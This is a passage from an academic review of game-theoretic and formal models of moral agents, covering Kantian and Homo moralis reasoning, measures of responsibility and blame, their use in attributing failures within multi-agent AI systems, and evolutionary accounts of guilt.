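In a larger group, a partly moral agent could ask what would happen if some of the others did the same. Fosgerau and Weibull (2026), in *Moral Consumers and the Environment*, formalize this with an agent who evaluates a strategy by the payoff she would get if each other person independently switched to it with probability κ. Here κ describes what she cares about, and she doesn't believe that anyone will actually copy her.

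Their consumers decide whether to buy something that damages the environment, and everyone bears an equal share of the damage. In a large population, a consumer buys if

value to her − price > κ × (expected damage − expected tax revenue from her purchase).

The revenue counts only if she knows that the government returns it to consumers. Suppose the good is worth €10 to her, costs €8 and does €5 of damage, and there is no tax. She doesn't buy it if κ = 0.5, because her gain of €2 is less than 0.5 × €5 = €2.50, but she does if κ = 0.3, because the threshold is then €1.50.

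Economists usually recommend a Pigovian tax, which equals the damage. Fosgerau and Weibull find that the best tax for moral consumers depends on what those consumers know. If all consumers have the same κ below 1 and know about the refund, the Pigovian tax remains the best, since the refund fully offsets the damage and consumers who imagine everyone doing the same see no reason to consume less. If they know about the damage but not the refund, the best tax is only 1 − κ times the damage, or €3.50 in the example with κ = 0.3. This ignorance is realistic, as surveys in Canada and Switzerland found that many residents did not know about their carbon-tax rebates.

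Tradable emission permits can have a similar effect. A consumer who understands that emissions are capped, and imagines others buying as she does, sees that this would raise the price of permits but not emissions. If the cap is tight enough, there is an equilibrium in which even very moral consumers who understand the cap behave selfishly.

A consumer who disliked the act of buying itself would not respond to the refund in this way. Fosgerau and Weibull's model cannot explain why parents at Israeli day-care centres collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a small fine (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), because in the model a fine can never increase the behaviour it punishes. Ellingsen and Mohlin (2026) can explain the finding with a form of guilt similar to the cost after defection but proportional to the harm done. If the fine compensates the people harmed, parents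 feel less guilty about being late. Fosgerau and Weibull regard the two mechanisms as complementary.

### Roemer's Kantian equilibrium

John Roemer, an economist and political scientist at Yale, keeps people's preferences the same in his model but changes how they choose. His *Kantian Equilibrium* (2010) defines a set of contributions as a Kantian equilibrium if no player would like everyone to change their contribution by the same factor.

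Roemer (2019), in *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, illustrates this with a lake where everybody fishes and keeps their own catch. Each hour that one person fishes makes the others' hours less productive. Suppose there are two fishers, and an hour's work brings in 12 − E fish, where E is their total hours. In the Nash equilibrium each fishes for 4 hours and catches 16 fish, but each would like both of them to cut their hours by a quarter. At 3 hours each, each catches 18, and neither wants both of them to raise or lower their hours by any further proportion. This is the Kantian equilibrium, and it is efficient. Roemer proves that Kantian equilibria are efficient when everyone contributes something and the others' contributions always help a player or always hurt her.

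Scaling matters when the players differ. Suppose fishing is tiring, and h hours of it are as bad as losing h²/2 fish for a strong fisher and h² fish for a weak one. If each could set a single number of hours for both, the strong fisher would choose 2.4 and the weak one 2, so they would not agree on one amount. But if the strong fisher works 3 hours and the weak one 1.5, the outcome is also efficient, and neither would want both to fish 10 percent more or 10 percent less.

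When the fishers are identical and effort is free, two Homo moralis agents fish for 12/(3 + κ) hours each, which is 4 hours at κ = 0 and 3 hours at κ = 1. The fully moral pair therefore fishes for as long as Roemer's fishers do. But Homo moralis at κ = 1 cooperates even with someone she knows will defect, whereas Roemer thinks cooperation needs trust. He doesn't claim that it is rational to ask the Kantian question in a game that strangers really will play only once. He also allows for "conditional Kantians", who recycle or join a strike once enough other people do.

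Roemer argues against putting morality into the utility function. When the players are identical, one can reproduce his equilibrium by having each maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs. When they differ, he finds no simple change of preferences that reproduces it. An economist would have to know the right outcome before adjusting the preferences to produce it.

### Altruism and guilt in the same games

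An altruist's utility is her own payoff plus α times her partner's. In the donation game, helping lowers her own payoff by c and raises her partner's by b, which is worth αb to her, so she helps when α exceeds c/b, the same threshold as for κ. The table compares her with Homo moralis and with two kinds of guilt-prone agent, again for b = 3 and c = 1.

| Ann's motive | Bob helps and is sure she will | Bob helps but gives her one chance in ten | Bob defects but is sure she will help |
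|---|---|---|---|
| Homo moralis | κ > 1/3 | κ > 1/3 | κ > 1/3 |
| Altruism | α > 1/3 | α > 1/3 | α > 1/3 |
| Belief-based guilt | θ > 1/3 | θ > 3.3 | θ > 1/3 |
| Guilt as inequality aversion | β > 1/4 | β > 1/4 | never helps |

An observer could not tell Homo moralis from an altruist in this game. On the lake, too, two altruists with α equal to κ fish for exactly as long as two Homo moralis agents. They differ when a partner behaves badly. If the other fisher works for 5 hours, an altruist with α = 1 cuts back to 1 hour, because that maximizes the total catch. She gets 6 fish and he gets 30. Homo kantiensis still fishes for her 3 hours, and the catch is 12 for her and 20 for him. The altruist is much easier to exploit, but she and her partner catch 36 fish in total instead of 32.

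Homo kantiensis can even be worse to deal with than a selfish person. Alger and Weibull give an example, suggested by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, that can be pictured as a telephone call that has been cut off. If one person calls back while the other waits, the caller gets 1 and the other gets 2. If both call or both wait, they get nothing. Suppose a visitor comes to a country where everybody always waits. A selfish visitor calls back, since 1 is better than nothing, and so does an altruist. Homo kantiensis asks which single strategy would be best if both people used it. The answer is to toss a coin, so half the time nobody calls and both get nothing.

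An altruist and a universaliser also count different harms. Fosgerau and Weibull point out that their universalising consumer ignores any damage she doesn't experience herself, because she only asks what would happen to her if others did the same. Harm to animals or future generations counts only as far as consumers mind it. An altruist counts such harm directly if her utility includes the welfare of those harmed.

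Homo moralis differs most clearly from a player with belief-based guilt in the trust game with payoffs of 5, 10 and 14, where a guilt-prone second player is more willing to share the more the first player expected. Homo moralis has to think of herself as equally likely to be in either role. Suppose her rule as first player is to trust. If her partner also trusts, a rule of grabbing instead of sharing gains her 4 when she is second player, or 2 on average across both roles. But if both players followed that rule, she would average 7 instead of 10. She therefore shares when 3κ exceeds 2(1 − κ), that is, when κ is above 0.4, regardless of what the first player expected.

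### Unequal positions and the choice of description

That calculation relied on an equal chance of being in either role. Alger and Weibull make the same assumption about a rich person who can give money to a poor one. If they have 100 and 20, and well-being is the logarithm of wealth, the rich person gives nothing when κ is at most 0.2, 20 when κ is 0.5, and 40 when κ is 1, which leaves both with 60. But if she knew that she could never have been the poor one, a general rule of giving would only cost her money, and she would keep it all whatever her κ. Alger and Weibull justify the assumption by arguing that selection works on a strategy's average success across both roles. This is reasonable for roles that people fall into by chance, but much less so for lasting ones.

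Whether people are "doing the same" depends on how their actions are described. Natalie Gold, in a review of Roemer's book *How We Cooperate*, cites the philosopher David Lewis's discussion of an interrupted telephone call. The two people need to do different things if the choices are "call" and "wait", but the same thing if the choices are "call if you made the original call" and "call if you didn't". Lewis thought it dangerous to define coordination as doing what others do, since that is true only under certain descriptions, some of them contrived. Gold objects that Roemer's theory needs such a description for every game. In a repeated game, both players could follow any of endless rules, so an economist can fit one to almost any behaviour after the fact. Roemer makes much the same complaint about economists who add motives to utility functions.

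Changing everyone's hours by 10 percent is only one way for everyone to do the same. If hunters divide their catch equally, scaling everyone's hours does not lead to an efficient result. The hunter has to ask instead how she would like it if everyone took a two-hour nap. Gold reports three replies from Roemer: that societies differ and not all of them will find the right rule, that evolution will favour those that do, and that the theory is mainly a recommendation to groups that want to cooperate rather than a description of how people think. Gold finds the last reply "a bit disingenuous", because Roemer also offers survey data on why people recycle and vote. It is still his most defensible position, and in the 2019 paper he says that the more complicated forms of Kantian reasoning are not natural.

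The connection with Kant is loose, as Roemer recognises. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, mentions rule utilitarianism as another reading, and shows that Kantian equilibria can be very hard to compute and that failing to coordinate on one can lead to large losses.

A more technical version of the description problem determines whether selfish players can exploit Kantian ones. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, study two people who contribute to a public good. If, for example, each gets the sum of both contributions minus half the square of their own, two selfish people contribute 1 each and get 1.5, while two Kantians contribute 2 each and get 2. A Kantian who meets a selfish partner and imagines scaling both contributions from zero gives about 1.62. She gets 1.31 and he gets 2.12,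 which is more than each gets when both are Kantian.

The result changes if she scales only what each player gives above the selfish amount of 1. Her partner gives exactly 1, so his contribution stays the same in her thought experiment. She then contributes 1 as well, and both get 1.5. With this baseline, Kantians never do worse than selfish players and do better when they meet each other, provided they settle on the efficient equilibrium. Sloev and Lianos conclude that the Kantian type is then evolutionarily stable, even if people meet at random. But they assume that players can recognise each other's type, while Alger and Weibull assume they cannot.

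The choice of baseline also affects who benefits. Sloev and Lianos (2026) prove in *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria* that in a broad class of games, any efficient outcome in which everyone contributes is a Kantian equilibrium for some set of minimum contributions. They see this as an advantage, because a society can first decide what is fair and then set the minimums to match. But the result also means the Kantian test can't determine how the players should share the gains from cooperation.

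## Measuring how responsible each agent is

When several agents cause harm together, a guilt-prone agent needs a way to judge how much of it she is responsible for. Of the three models of guilt, only the belief-based one includes a test for this. By that test, neither of two thieves who rob the same victim is responsible, because the victim would still have been harmed if only one of them had abstained.

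Psychologists distinguish causation, responsibility and blame, though people often use the word "responsible" for all three. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which tests language models on such judgements, draws on theories by Weiner, Shaver and Malle in which a person can cause an outcome without being responsible for it, and be responsible without deserving blame. For Weiner, responsibility depends largely on control, meaning whether the person could have acted otherwise, and mitigating circumstances can then reduce the blame. Computer scientists have tried to quantify all three. A model of guilt could use their measures, although the measures don't model guilt themselves.

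### How close one act came to being decisive

The simplest test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened anyway. It fails for an election that Mr B wins 11–0, because he would have won without any one of his voters, and so nobody caused his victory. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, get round this by allowing other things to change first. Let k be the smallest number of other changes after which the outcome depends on the act. The degree of responsibility is then

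1/(k + 1).

In the 11–0 vote, five other voters must switch before the result depends on a single vote, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, each of the six people who voted for the winner is decisive and has responsibility 1. In a 1001–0 vote, each voter's responsibility is 1/501. People who voted for the loser have no responsibility for the victory because they did not cause it.

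These numbers add up to 6 in the 6–5 vote and to about 1.8 in the 11–0 vote, so they are not shares of a fixed total. The formula also counts how many changes are necessary but ignores how large they are. Halpern's later paper *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives an example in which one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls one. If the first voter can split her votes 500–500, that one change makes the second voter's vote decisive, so he has responsibility 1/2, which seems far too much.

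An agent's degree of responsibility can also depend on how much detail the modeller includes. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. If the model includes only who threw, each has responsibility 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit, Suzy has 1 and Billy 0. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) object to the second result, arguing that if Suzy and Billy were assassins who fired at the same person, few people would excuse the one whose bullet arrived a moment later. This seems right as a judgement of the assassins, but less obviously right about who killed the victim.

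The degree of responsibility does not depend on the agent's beliefs, so Chockler and Halpern define a separate measure, the degree of blame, as the average responsibility the agent would have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle has a live bullet but not which one. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10 if he thinks all the rifles are equally likely to have it. Blame can also be calculated from the beliefs an agent should have had. A doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its documented side effects has zero blame by his own beliefs but high blame by what he should have known.

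Chockler and Halpern deliberately left intentions and the merits of alternative actions out of their measure of responsibility. They point out that Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging him morally also requires knowing what else he could have done and what would have followed.

### What another act would have changed, and at what cost

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the alternatives. They compare the act with each other act the agent could have chosen:

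blameworthiness = (chance of the outcome after the act − its chance after the alternative) × (N − extra cost of the alternative)/N.

If the difference in chances or the extra cost is negative, it counts as zero. The chances come from the agent's beliefs before acting, or from the beliefs she ought to have had. N is a number larger than the cost of any available act. The larger N is, the less cost matters as an excuse. If there are several alternatives, the agent's blameworthiness is the highest result any of them gives.

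In one of their examples, six people will die unless the agent pulls a lever. If he pulls it, five of them still die, but the sixth dies only with probability 0.2. An agent who does nothing is not blameworthy for the five deaths, since he could not have affected them. For the sixth, pulling the lever would have reduced the probability of death by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. His blameworthiness for that death also depends on the cost of pulling the lever. The costs below are illustrative.

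| Extra cost of pulling the lever | Blameworthiness if N = 10 | Blameworthiness if N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 0.08 | 0.73 |

Allowing for cost is sensible, because we don't usually blame people for not giving up their lives to save somebody else. But when the cost is 9, the choice of N determines whether the agent is almost innocent or largely to blame, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say only that N will depend on the situation. The formula is therefore better for ranking agents within one situation than for measuring how blameworthy any of them is.

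This measure of blameworthiness also differs from belief-based guilt in the donation game. If Ann refuses to help Bob when helping would have cost her 1 and would certainly have changed the outcome, then with N = 10 her blameworthiness for his going without help is 0.9. It is 0.9 even if Bob never expected help, in which case she would feel no belief-based guilt.

Blameworthiness is assessed for one outcome at a time. In the trolley problem, a man who diverts a trolley from five people onto one is fully blameworthy for that death, although most people think he acted reasonably. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner account for this difference with a separate definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if she would not have chosen the act if it had no effect on that outcome. The man would have pulled the lever even if the side track had been empty, so he did not intend the death.

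Praise needs a separate definition, because the formula for blame would make Bob fully praiseworthy for Tom's survival whenever he could have shot Tom and didn't. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare a praiseworthy act only with a default, such as doing nothing, and give more credit for an act that requires a greater sacrifice.

### When nobody could have changed the outcome alone

The formula fails for groups. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) analyses a version of the problem in which 100 fishermen live by a lake, and all the fish will die if at least 10 of them overfish. Each fisherman expects at least 10 others to overfish. They all overfish, and the fish die.

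One fisherman's restraint matters only if exactly nine others overfish. If each of the 100 fishermen puts the chance of that at 1 in 1,000, each one's blameworthiness is at most 0.001 and the total is at most 0.1, even though together they destroyed the lake. They can't be faulted for failing to foresee the outcome, because their predictions were correct.

Friedenberg and Halpern apply the formula to the group first. They replace the alternative act with what the fishermen could have brought about by coordinating, for example by installing sensors or lobbying for catch limits, and consider what that would have cost. If no two fishermen speak the same language, coordination is so difficult that the group's blameworthiness is close to zero. If a system of fines would have been cheap and effective, the group's blameworthiness is high. This depends on whether the fishermen could have coordinated,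 regardless of whether they wanted to.

They divide the group's blame by the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to share the gains from cooperation. A member's share is the amount by which the group's blameworthiness rises when he joins, averaged over all the orders in which the members could join one at a time. Suppose restraint and coordination cost nothing, and each group controls only its own members' fishing. A group can then save the fish only if it has at least 91 members, so its blameworthiness jumps from 0 to 1 when the 91st fisherman joins. Each of the 100 fishermen is equally likely to be the 91st, so each gets 1/100 of the blame.

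There is a good argument for this rule. Young proved in 1985 that it is the only one that meets three conditions:

- The shares add up to the blame of the whole group.
- Renaming the agents doesn't change their shares.
- An agent who adds more to the blame of every group in one situation than in another gets at least as large a share in the first.

The results are less obvious when costs and beliefs differ. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone agrees should pass, and five members vote no. One of the five believes that each of the other six has a 60 percent chance of voting yes. She also believes that any n members could use social pressure to raise everyone's chance by 5n percentage points, at a cost of 100 each, and that switching her own vote would cost her 2,000. On these beliefs, the committee's blameworthiness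 is 0.390 and her share is 0.073. If switching cost her 500, her share would be 0.120. A member with the same beliefs who votes yes still has a share of 0.022, because she could have pressured the others.

Less effective pressure can increase a member's share of the blame. If each person's pressure adds 3 points instead of 5, the committee's blameworthiness falls to 0.317, but the share of the member who faces a cost of 2,000 rises to 0.079, because her vote matters more when the group has less influence.

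Friedenberg and Halpern require the members' shares of blame to add up to the group's total, but not everyone accepts this condition. They cite the philosopher David Cooper, who compared a group's responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination and not from any ingredient in a measurable amount. In some court cases, each of several wrongdoers is liable for the full damages, though Friedenberg and Halpern think this reflects considerations other than blame. Their method is also hard to apply because it requires estimating what every possible subgroup could have achieved, and at what cost.

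### Power before the event, causation after it

Baier and colleagues represent a situation as a game in which players move in turn, possibly without seeing all of each other's moves. They define three kinds of responsibility for a bad event, without using costs.

- A group has forward responsibility if, before play begins, it has a strategy that prevents the event whatever everyone else does.
- It has strategic backward responsibility if, at some point in the actual course of play, it could still have guaranteed prevention with the knowledge it had.
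- It has causal backward responsibility if a different strategy on its part would have prevented the event, given the strategies the others were in fact following. It need not have known this.

In each case, a group counts as responsible only if it has no superfluous members. Baier and colleagues then assign the value 1 to every group that contains a responsible group and 0 to all others, and use the Shapley value to divide responsibility among the agents.

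One of their examples involves three prison guards. Guard 1 can load a gun, which guard 2 can then fire without knowing whether it is loaded. Guard 3, who sees everything, can shoot the prisoner with a second gun that is already loaded. To guarantee in advance that the prisoner survives, guard 3 must cooperate with at least one of the other two. If the guards join a group in random order, guard 3 completes a group that can prevent the death unless he joins first, so his forward responsibility is 2/3, and the other two have 1/6 each.

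Suppose guard 1 loads the gun, guard 2 holds his fire and guard 3 shoots. Strategic backward responsibility falls entirely on guard 3, who could have saved the prisoner and knew it. Causal responsibility depends on what guard 3 would have done if guard 1 had not loaded the other gun. If he would still have shot, he is fully responsible. If he would have held back, he and guard 1 each get 1/2.

A similar calculation can assign someone responsibility for setting a bad example. Suppose three accident victims each need a helper, and four bystanders arrive one after another, but only the first helps. If none of the other three would have helped under any circumstances, each of those three has causal responsibility 1/3. But if the fourth would have helped if the third had, the third has responsibility 2/3 and the second and fourth have 1/6 each.

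*Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) uses formal logic to analyse blame. It builds on the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that people are morally responsible only for what they could have avoided. A group is to blame for an outcome that occurred if the group had a strategy that would certainly have prevented it. A gun owner who leaves his weapon within a child's reach is therefore to blame for the resulting death, even though he did nothing that made it inevitable.

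Naumov and Tao use this definition to derive a complete set of axioms for games in which everyone moves once. For example, the empty group is never to blame, and any group that contains a blamable group is also blamable. Another axiom, which they call fairness, has the odd consequence that if a group is to blame for an outcome in one course of play, it is to blame in every course of play with that outcome, whatever its members did. Their logic has no degrees of blame and no way to divide it.

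### The lake under each measure

These definitions give very different results for the fishermen. The table compares the case in which all 100 overfish with one in which exactly 10 do, just enough to kill the fish. It assumes that restraint and coordination are free, that each fisherman correctly predicts what the others will do, and that nobody can observe the others before deciding.

| Measure | Each fisherman, if all 100 overfish | Each overfisher, if exactly 10 overfish | Information about beliefs and costs |
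|---|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility (Chockler and Halpern) | 1/91 | 1 | None |
| Individual blameworthiness (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner) | 0 | 1 | Beliefs about the effects of one's own acts; the cost of each act; N |
| Share of group blame (Friedenberg and Halpern) | 1/100 | 1/10 | Beliefs about what each group could achieve; the cost to each group; N |
| Forward responsibility (Baier and colleagues) | 1/100 | 1/100 | What players can observe; no costs |
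| Strategic backward responsibility (Baier and colleagues) | 1/100 | 1/100 | What players knew at each point; no costs |
| Causal backward responsibility (Baier and colleagues) | 1/100 | 1/10 | No beliefs or costs, but everyone's full strategy |
| Blame in the logic of Naumov and Tao | Only groups of 91 or more | Only groups of 91 or more | None |

When exactly 10 overfish, forward and strategic responsibility also give 1/100 to each of the 90 who held back. Both measure the power to prevent the collapse, which all the fishermen had equally. They may be useful for deciding whom to put in charge of the lake, but they are a poor basis for guilt. Individual blameworthiness has the opposite fault, since it assigns no blame to anyone when everyone overfishes.

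Belief-based guilt has the same fault because it also holds the others' conduct fixed. A fisherman who expects 99 others to overfish expects to feel no guilt for joining them, however large his θ. If he instead lost utility in proportion to his share of group blame or of causal backward responsibility, he could reduce that share from 1/100 to zero by holding back. A large enough penalty would make this worthwhile, even though it would not save any fish.

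None of these comparisons shows how the other agents would have responded if they had known that one agent would act differently. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides a framework for this question. Its causal games can represent players who choose new strategies when the situation changes, and they include earlier causal models of blame and intention as special cases.

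### Applications to artificial agents

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the Shapley division to situations involving chance. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, and they crash unless at least one of them stops. A car that brakes may still fail to stop, with probability 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second. Neither brakes, and they crash.

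If both had braked, the chance of a crash would still have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so only 0.88 is left to divide. Mu and Najib assume that any car outside the group being considered does its best to avoid the crash. The chance of a crash is 0.6 if only the first car fails to brake and 0.2 if only the second does.

| Order of joining | First car adds | Second car adds |
|---|---|---|
| First car, then second | 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.40 |
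| Second car, then first | 1 − 0.2 = 0.80 | 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.24 |

The first car is more responsible because its brakes were more likely to work. If both cars brake and crash anyway, neither has any responsibility. By contrast, if each car knew that the other would not brake, and braking had no downside, their individual blameworthiness would be 0.8 and 0.4. These values add up to 1.2, which is more than the 0.88 by which the cars could have reduced the probability of a crash if both had braked.

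Mu and Najib also show how to compute equilibria among agents whose utility includes both their reward and their degree of responsibility. This comes close to a formal model of guilt in which an agent dislikes being responsible for harm, whether or not it disappoints anyone. But the measure of responsibility does not include beliefs or costs, and Mu and Najib do not present it as an account of moral responsibility.

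When a team of language models fails at a task, developers can use measures of responsibility to work out which one to fix. In *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) score each agent by multiplying its Shapley value by the improvement expected if it had performed normally. They tested the method on 184 failures in which human annotators had identified the agent at fault and the decisive mistake.

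In short runs by automatically generated teams, the method found the decisive step 36.2 percent of the time, compared with 25.5 percent for the best alternative. In longer runs by hand-built teams, the figures were 18.2 and 7.0 percent. The method was not consistently better at identifying the agent responsible than GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was when it read the whole log. In the generated teams' runs, the method was right 48.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o 54.3 percent. In the hand-built teams' runs, the figures were 56.8 and 55.2 percent.

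The diagnoses were still useful. When Ma and colleagues had GPT-4o repair the step that their method identified as responsible for the failure in 50 failed runs, the success rate rose from 15.4 to 37.8 percent. Random changes raised it only to 18.3 percent.

The same division can serve as a training signal. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes using the Shapley value to split a team's score among its language models, with negative shares for those that made the result worse. Other methods assess one contribution at a time. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method by Chen and colleagues that replays a conversation without one message to see what difference that message made. This takes less computation than considering every possible group, but it has the fishermen's problem. If two agents make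 the same fatal mistake, removing either message leaves the failure in place, so both agents appear blameless.

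## Evolutionary models: when guilt-prone agents survive

A measure of responsibility could help an agent decide how guilty to feel, but it doesn't explain why agents would evolve to feel guilt at all. Guilty people suffer, withdraw from company, confess to things nobody had noticed and accept punishment readily. Someone with no conscience could cooperate only when it benefited them and cheat otherwise. *Understanding Guilt* points out that the harm guilt does to the person who feels it might well outweigh its benefits to them, in which case natural selection should have removed it.

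The philosophers Michael Deem and Grant Ramsey consider in *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Guilt* (2016) whether guilt may be bad for individuals but good for their groups. Rosenstock and O'Connor call explanations of this kind "notoriously fraught". Members without guilt still do best inside each group, so most modellers look for a benefit to the individual. When they quantify guilt, it reduces an agent's payoff after the agent defects.

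### A conscience that others can see

In *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) trace one explanation for guilt to the biologist Robert Trivers, who speculated in 1971 that it evolved because it makes defection less attractive. Someone who expects to feel bad about cheating a friend resists a small gain now and keeps the friendship. This explains guilt where cheating would be a mistake in the long run, but the economist Robert Frank observed that people also avoid cheating partners they are unlikely to meet again.

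Frank argued in a 1987 article that a self-interested person would choose to have a conscience if others could see it and it were hard to fake, because people would then pick that person as a partner. He developed the argument in his book *Passions within Reason* (1988).

The trust game with payoffs of 5, 10 and 14 shows how this could work. Some second players are guilt-prone and always share, and the rest feel no guilt and always grab. If first players could always tell the two types apart, they would trust only the guilt-prone, who would get 10 while the others got 5. If they could not tell them apart at all, a guiltless player whom they trusted would get 14 and a guilt-prone one 10. In an intermediate case, first players judge a player's type correctly 80 percent of the time, know how common each type is, and trust anyone who is more likely than not to share.

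| Guilt-prone share of the population | Whom first players trust | Average payoff with guilt | Average payoff without guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | Nobody | 5 | 5 |
| 20% to 80% | Those who seem guilt-prone | 9 | 6.8 |
| Above 80% | Everybody | 10 | 14 |

Guilt spreads in the middle range until 80 percent of people are guilt-prone, the point at which first players stop checking for the sign of guilt. Guilt-prone and guiltless people then coexist. The sign also has to be fairly reliable. If first players read it correctly less than 64 percent of the time, guiltless people would earn more even in the middle range. Guilt-prone people also gain no advantage while they are rare, because most people who seem guilt-prone are then guiltless.

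How hard guilt is to fake is an empirical question. Research that Rosenstock and O'Connor cite found that people give some weight to signs of remorse when deciding whether to forgive, but that guilt, unlike some other emotions, has no characteristic facial expression or posture. This weakens Frank's case but does not refute it. *An Evolutionary Account of Guilt* adds that a theory must explain why people would respond well to someone who shows guilt after a misdeed, rather than ignore or exploit the guilt. In Frank's account, they respond well out of self-interest, because the guilty person is a better partner than the alternatives.

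### Guilt before the act and after it

O'Connor (2016), in *The Evolution of Guilt*, distinguishes the benefits of guilt before bad behaviour from its benefits afterwards. Beforehand, the prospect of guilt can keep a person from cheating people who would retaliate or punish her. It can also keep her committed to a risky joint project. Suppose two hunters have agreed to hunt a stag, which takes both of them, and one is tempted to chase a hare instead. Anticipated guilt about deserting may keep him at his post, which leaves him better off if his partner stays too.

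Games contain behaviour and payoffs but no emotions, so a conclusion about guilt requires a further inference. As O'Connor explains in *Guilt, Games, and Evolution* (2016), if a behaviour is beneficial and an emotion causes it, selection should favour the emotion as well. This inference depends on guilt actually causing the behaviour. There is decent evidence that guilt makes people apologise and repair the harm, but, as Miceli and Castelfranchi point out, guilty people quite often disparage the victim instead.

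Guilt after bad behaviour benefits agents by helping them repair cooperation after a mistake. Two families might share meat after every hunt until one keeps everything on a single hungry day. The other retaliates next time, and the sharing ends. An apology could save the arrangement if the wronged family has reason to believe it.

Rosenstock and O'Connor build this into a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A player gets 3 for cheating a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being cheated. After each round the game continues with a fixed probability, which is 95 percent in most of their simulations and gives an average of 20 rounds. Each player makes the wrong move by accident 1 percent of the time. One strategy, the grim trigger, cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for good. In a game of exactly 20 rounds, two grim triggers have about a one in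 three chance of at least one slip, which ends their cooperation.

The guilt-prone strategy in this model is a grim trigger that gives up some payoff to apologise after its own defections and forgives partners who apologise. It can be exploited by fakers, who always defect and always apologise. Fakers can be kept in check because people often see through them and because each apology lowers their payoff. This loss hurts fakers more because they apologise after every round, while an honest player apologises once and then has a long spell of cooperation ahead.

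Leaving accidents aside, two guilt-prone players each get a payoff of 2 a round, or 40 over 20 rounds. A faker gets 3 a round from a guilt-prone partner until an apology fails, and 1 a round after that.

| Chance that a fake apology works | Rounds before one fails or the game ends | Faker's total before apology costs | Cost per apology that makes faking unprofitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.9 | 33.8 | None needed |
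| 95% | 10.3 | 40.5 | About 0.05 |
| 100% | 20 | 60 | 1 |

So people don't have to be good at detecting fakes. In a long relationship, catching one false apology in ten is enough.

Rosenstock and O'Connor find that unconditional cooperation is never evolutionarily stable. Faking apologies is not stable either, because plain defectors, who give up no payoff to apologise, eventually replace the fakers. Unconditional defection is always stable, so a few guilt-prone players cannot spread among defectors. Guilt-proneness is also stable over a wide range of conditions. The harder an apology is to fake, the less payoff the apologiser needs to give up, and longer relationships relax both requirements.

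Guilt can be stable once it is common and still be unlikely to become common. To measure how likely it was, Rosenstock and O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations from different starting mixtures of cooperators, defectors, guilt-prone players and fakers, and counted how often guilt won. When fake apologies worked 95 percent of the time, guilt did best with an apology cost of 0.4. At 90 percent, the best cost was 0.2. When fakes worked less often than that, any cost made guilt less likely to win, because honest players bore it to prove a sincerity their partners could already see. Guilt did better still when only the fakers bore an extra cost, as they would if people demanded more from an apologiser who seemed insincere.

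Guilt-prone players apologise and accept apologies, and their strategy succeeds only because the same players do both. Rosenstock and O'Connor acknowledge that they do not explain how the two behaviours became linked. This gap matters because a player who apologises among others who never forgive lowers their own payoff and gains nothing.

### A guilt level, a threshold and a cost

Pereira and colleagues model guilt as an internal state of the agent. They borrow the idea from Ronald Arkin's 2009 design for battlefield robots, in which a guilt value rises with each wrongful use of lethal force until the robot can no longer fire. Each simulated agent has a fixed threshold G and a guilt level g, which starts at 0 and rises by 1 whenever the agent does something it counts as wrong. Once g reaches G, the agent can pay a cost γ to lower g by 1, and it may also change its behaviour. The payment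 can represent an apology or self-punishment, and the partner gets nothing from it.

Pereira and colleagues begin with two extreme values of the guilt threshold, G. An agent with an infinite threshold never feels guilty. An agent with G = 0 feels guilty the first time it defects. It may then keep defecting and incur the guilt penalty, or become a repenter by switching to cooperation.

In the first model, a repenter feels guilty about defecting, whatever its partner does. Suppose a repenter plays five rounds of the donation game against a defector that never feels guilty, with b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 1.5.

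| Round | Repenter | Defector | Repenter's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, then pays γ | Defects | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | −1 | 3 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | −1 | 3 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | −1 | 3 |
| Total | | | −5.5 | 12 |

The repenter punishes itself for treating the defector as the defector treated it, then lets itself be exploited for the rest of the game. Two repenters do quite well together, scoring 6.5 each, but a defector scores nearly twice that against a repenter. Changing γ doesn't help, because γ is never deducted from the defector's payoff. In the simulations, defectors dominated the population at every value of γ.

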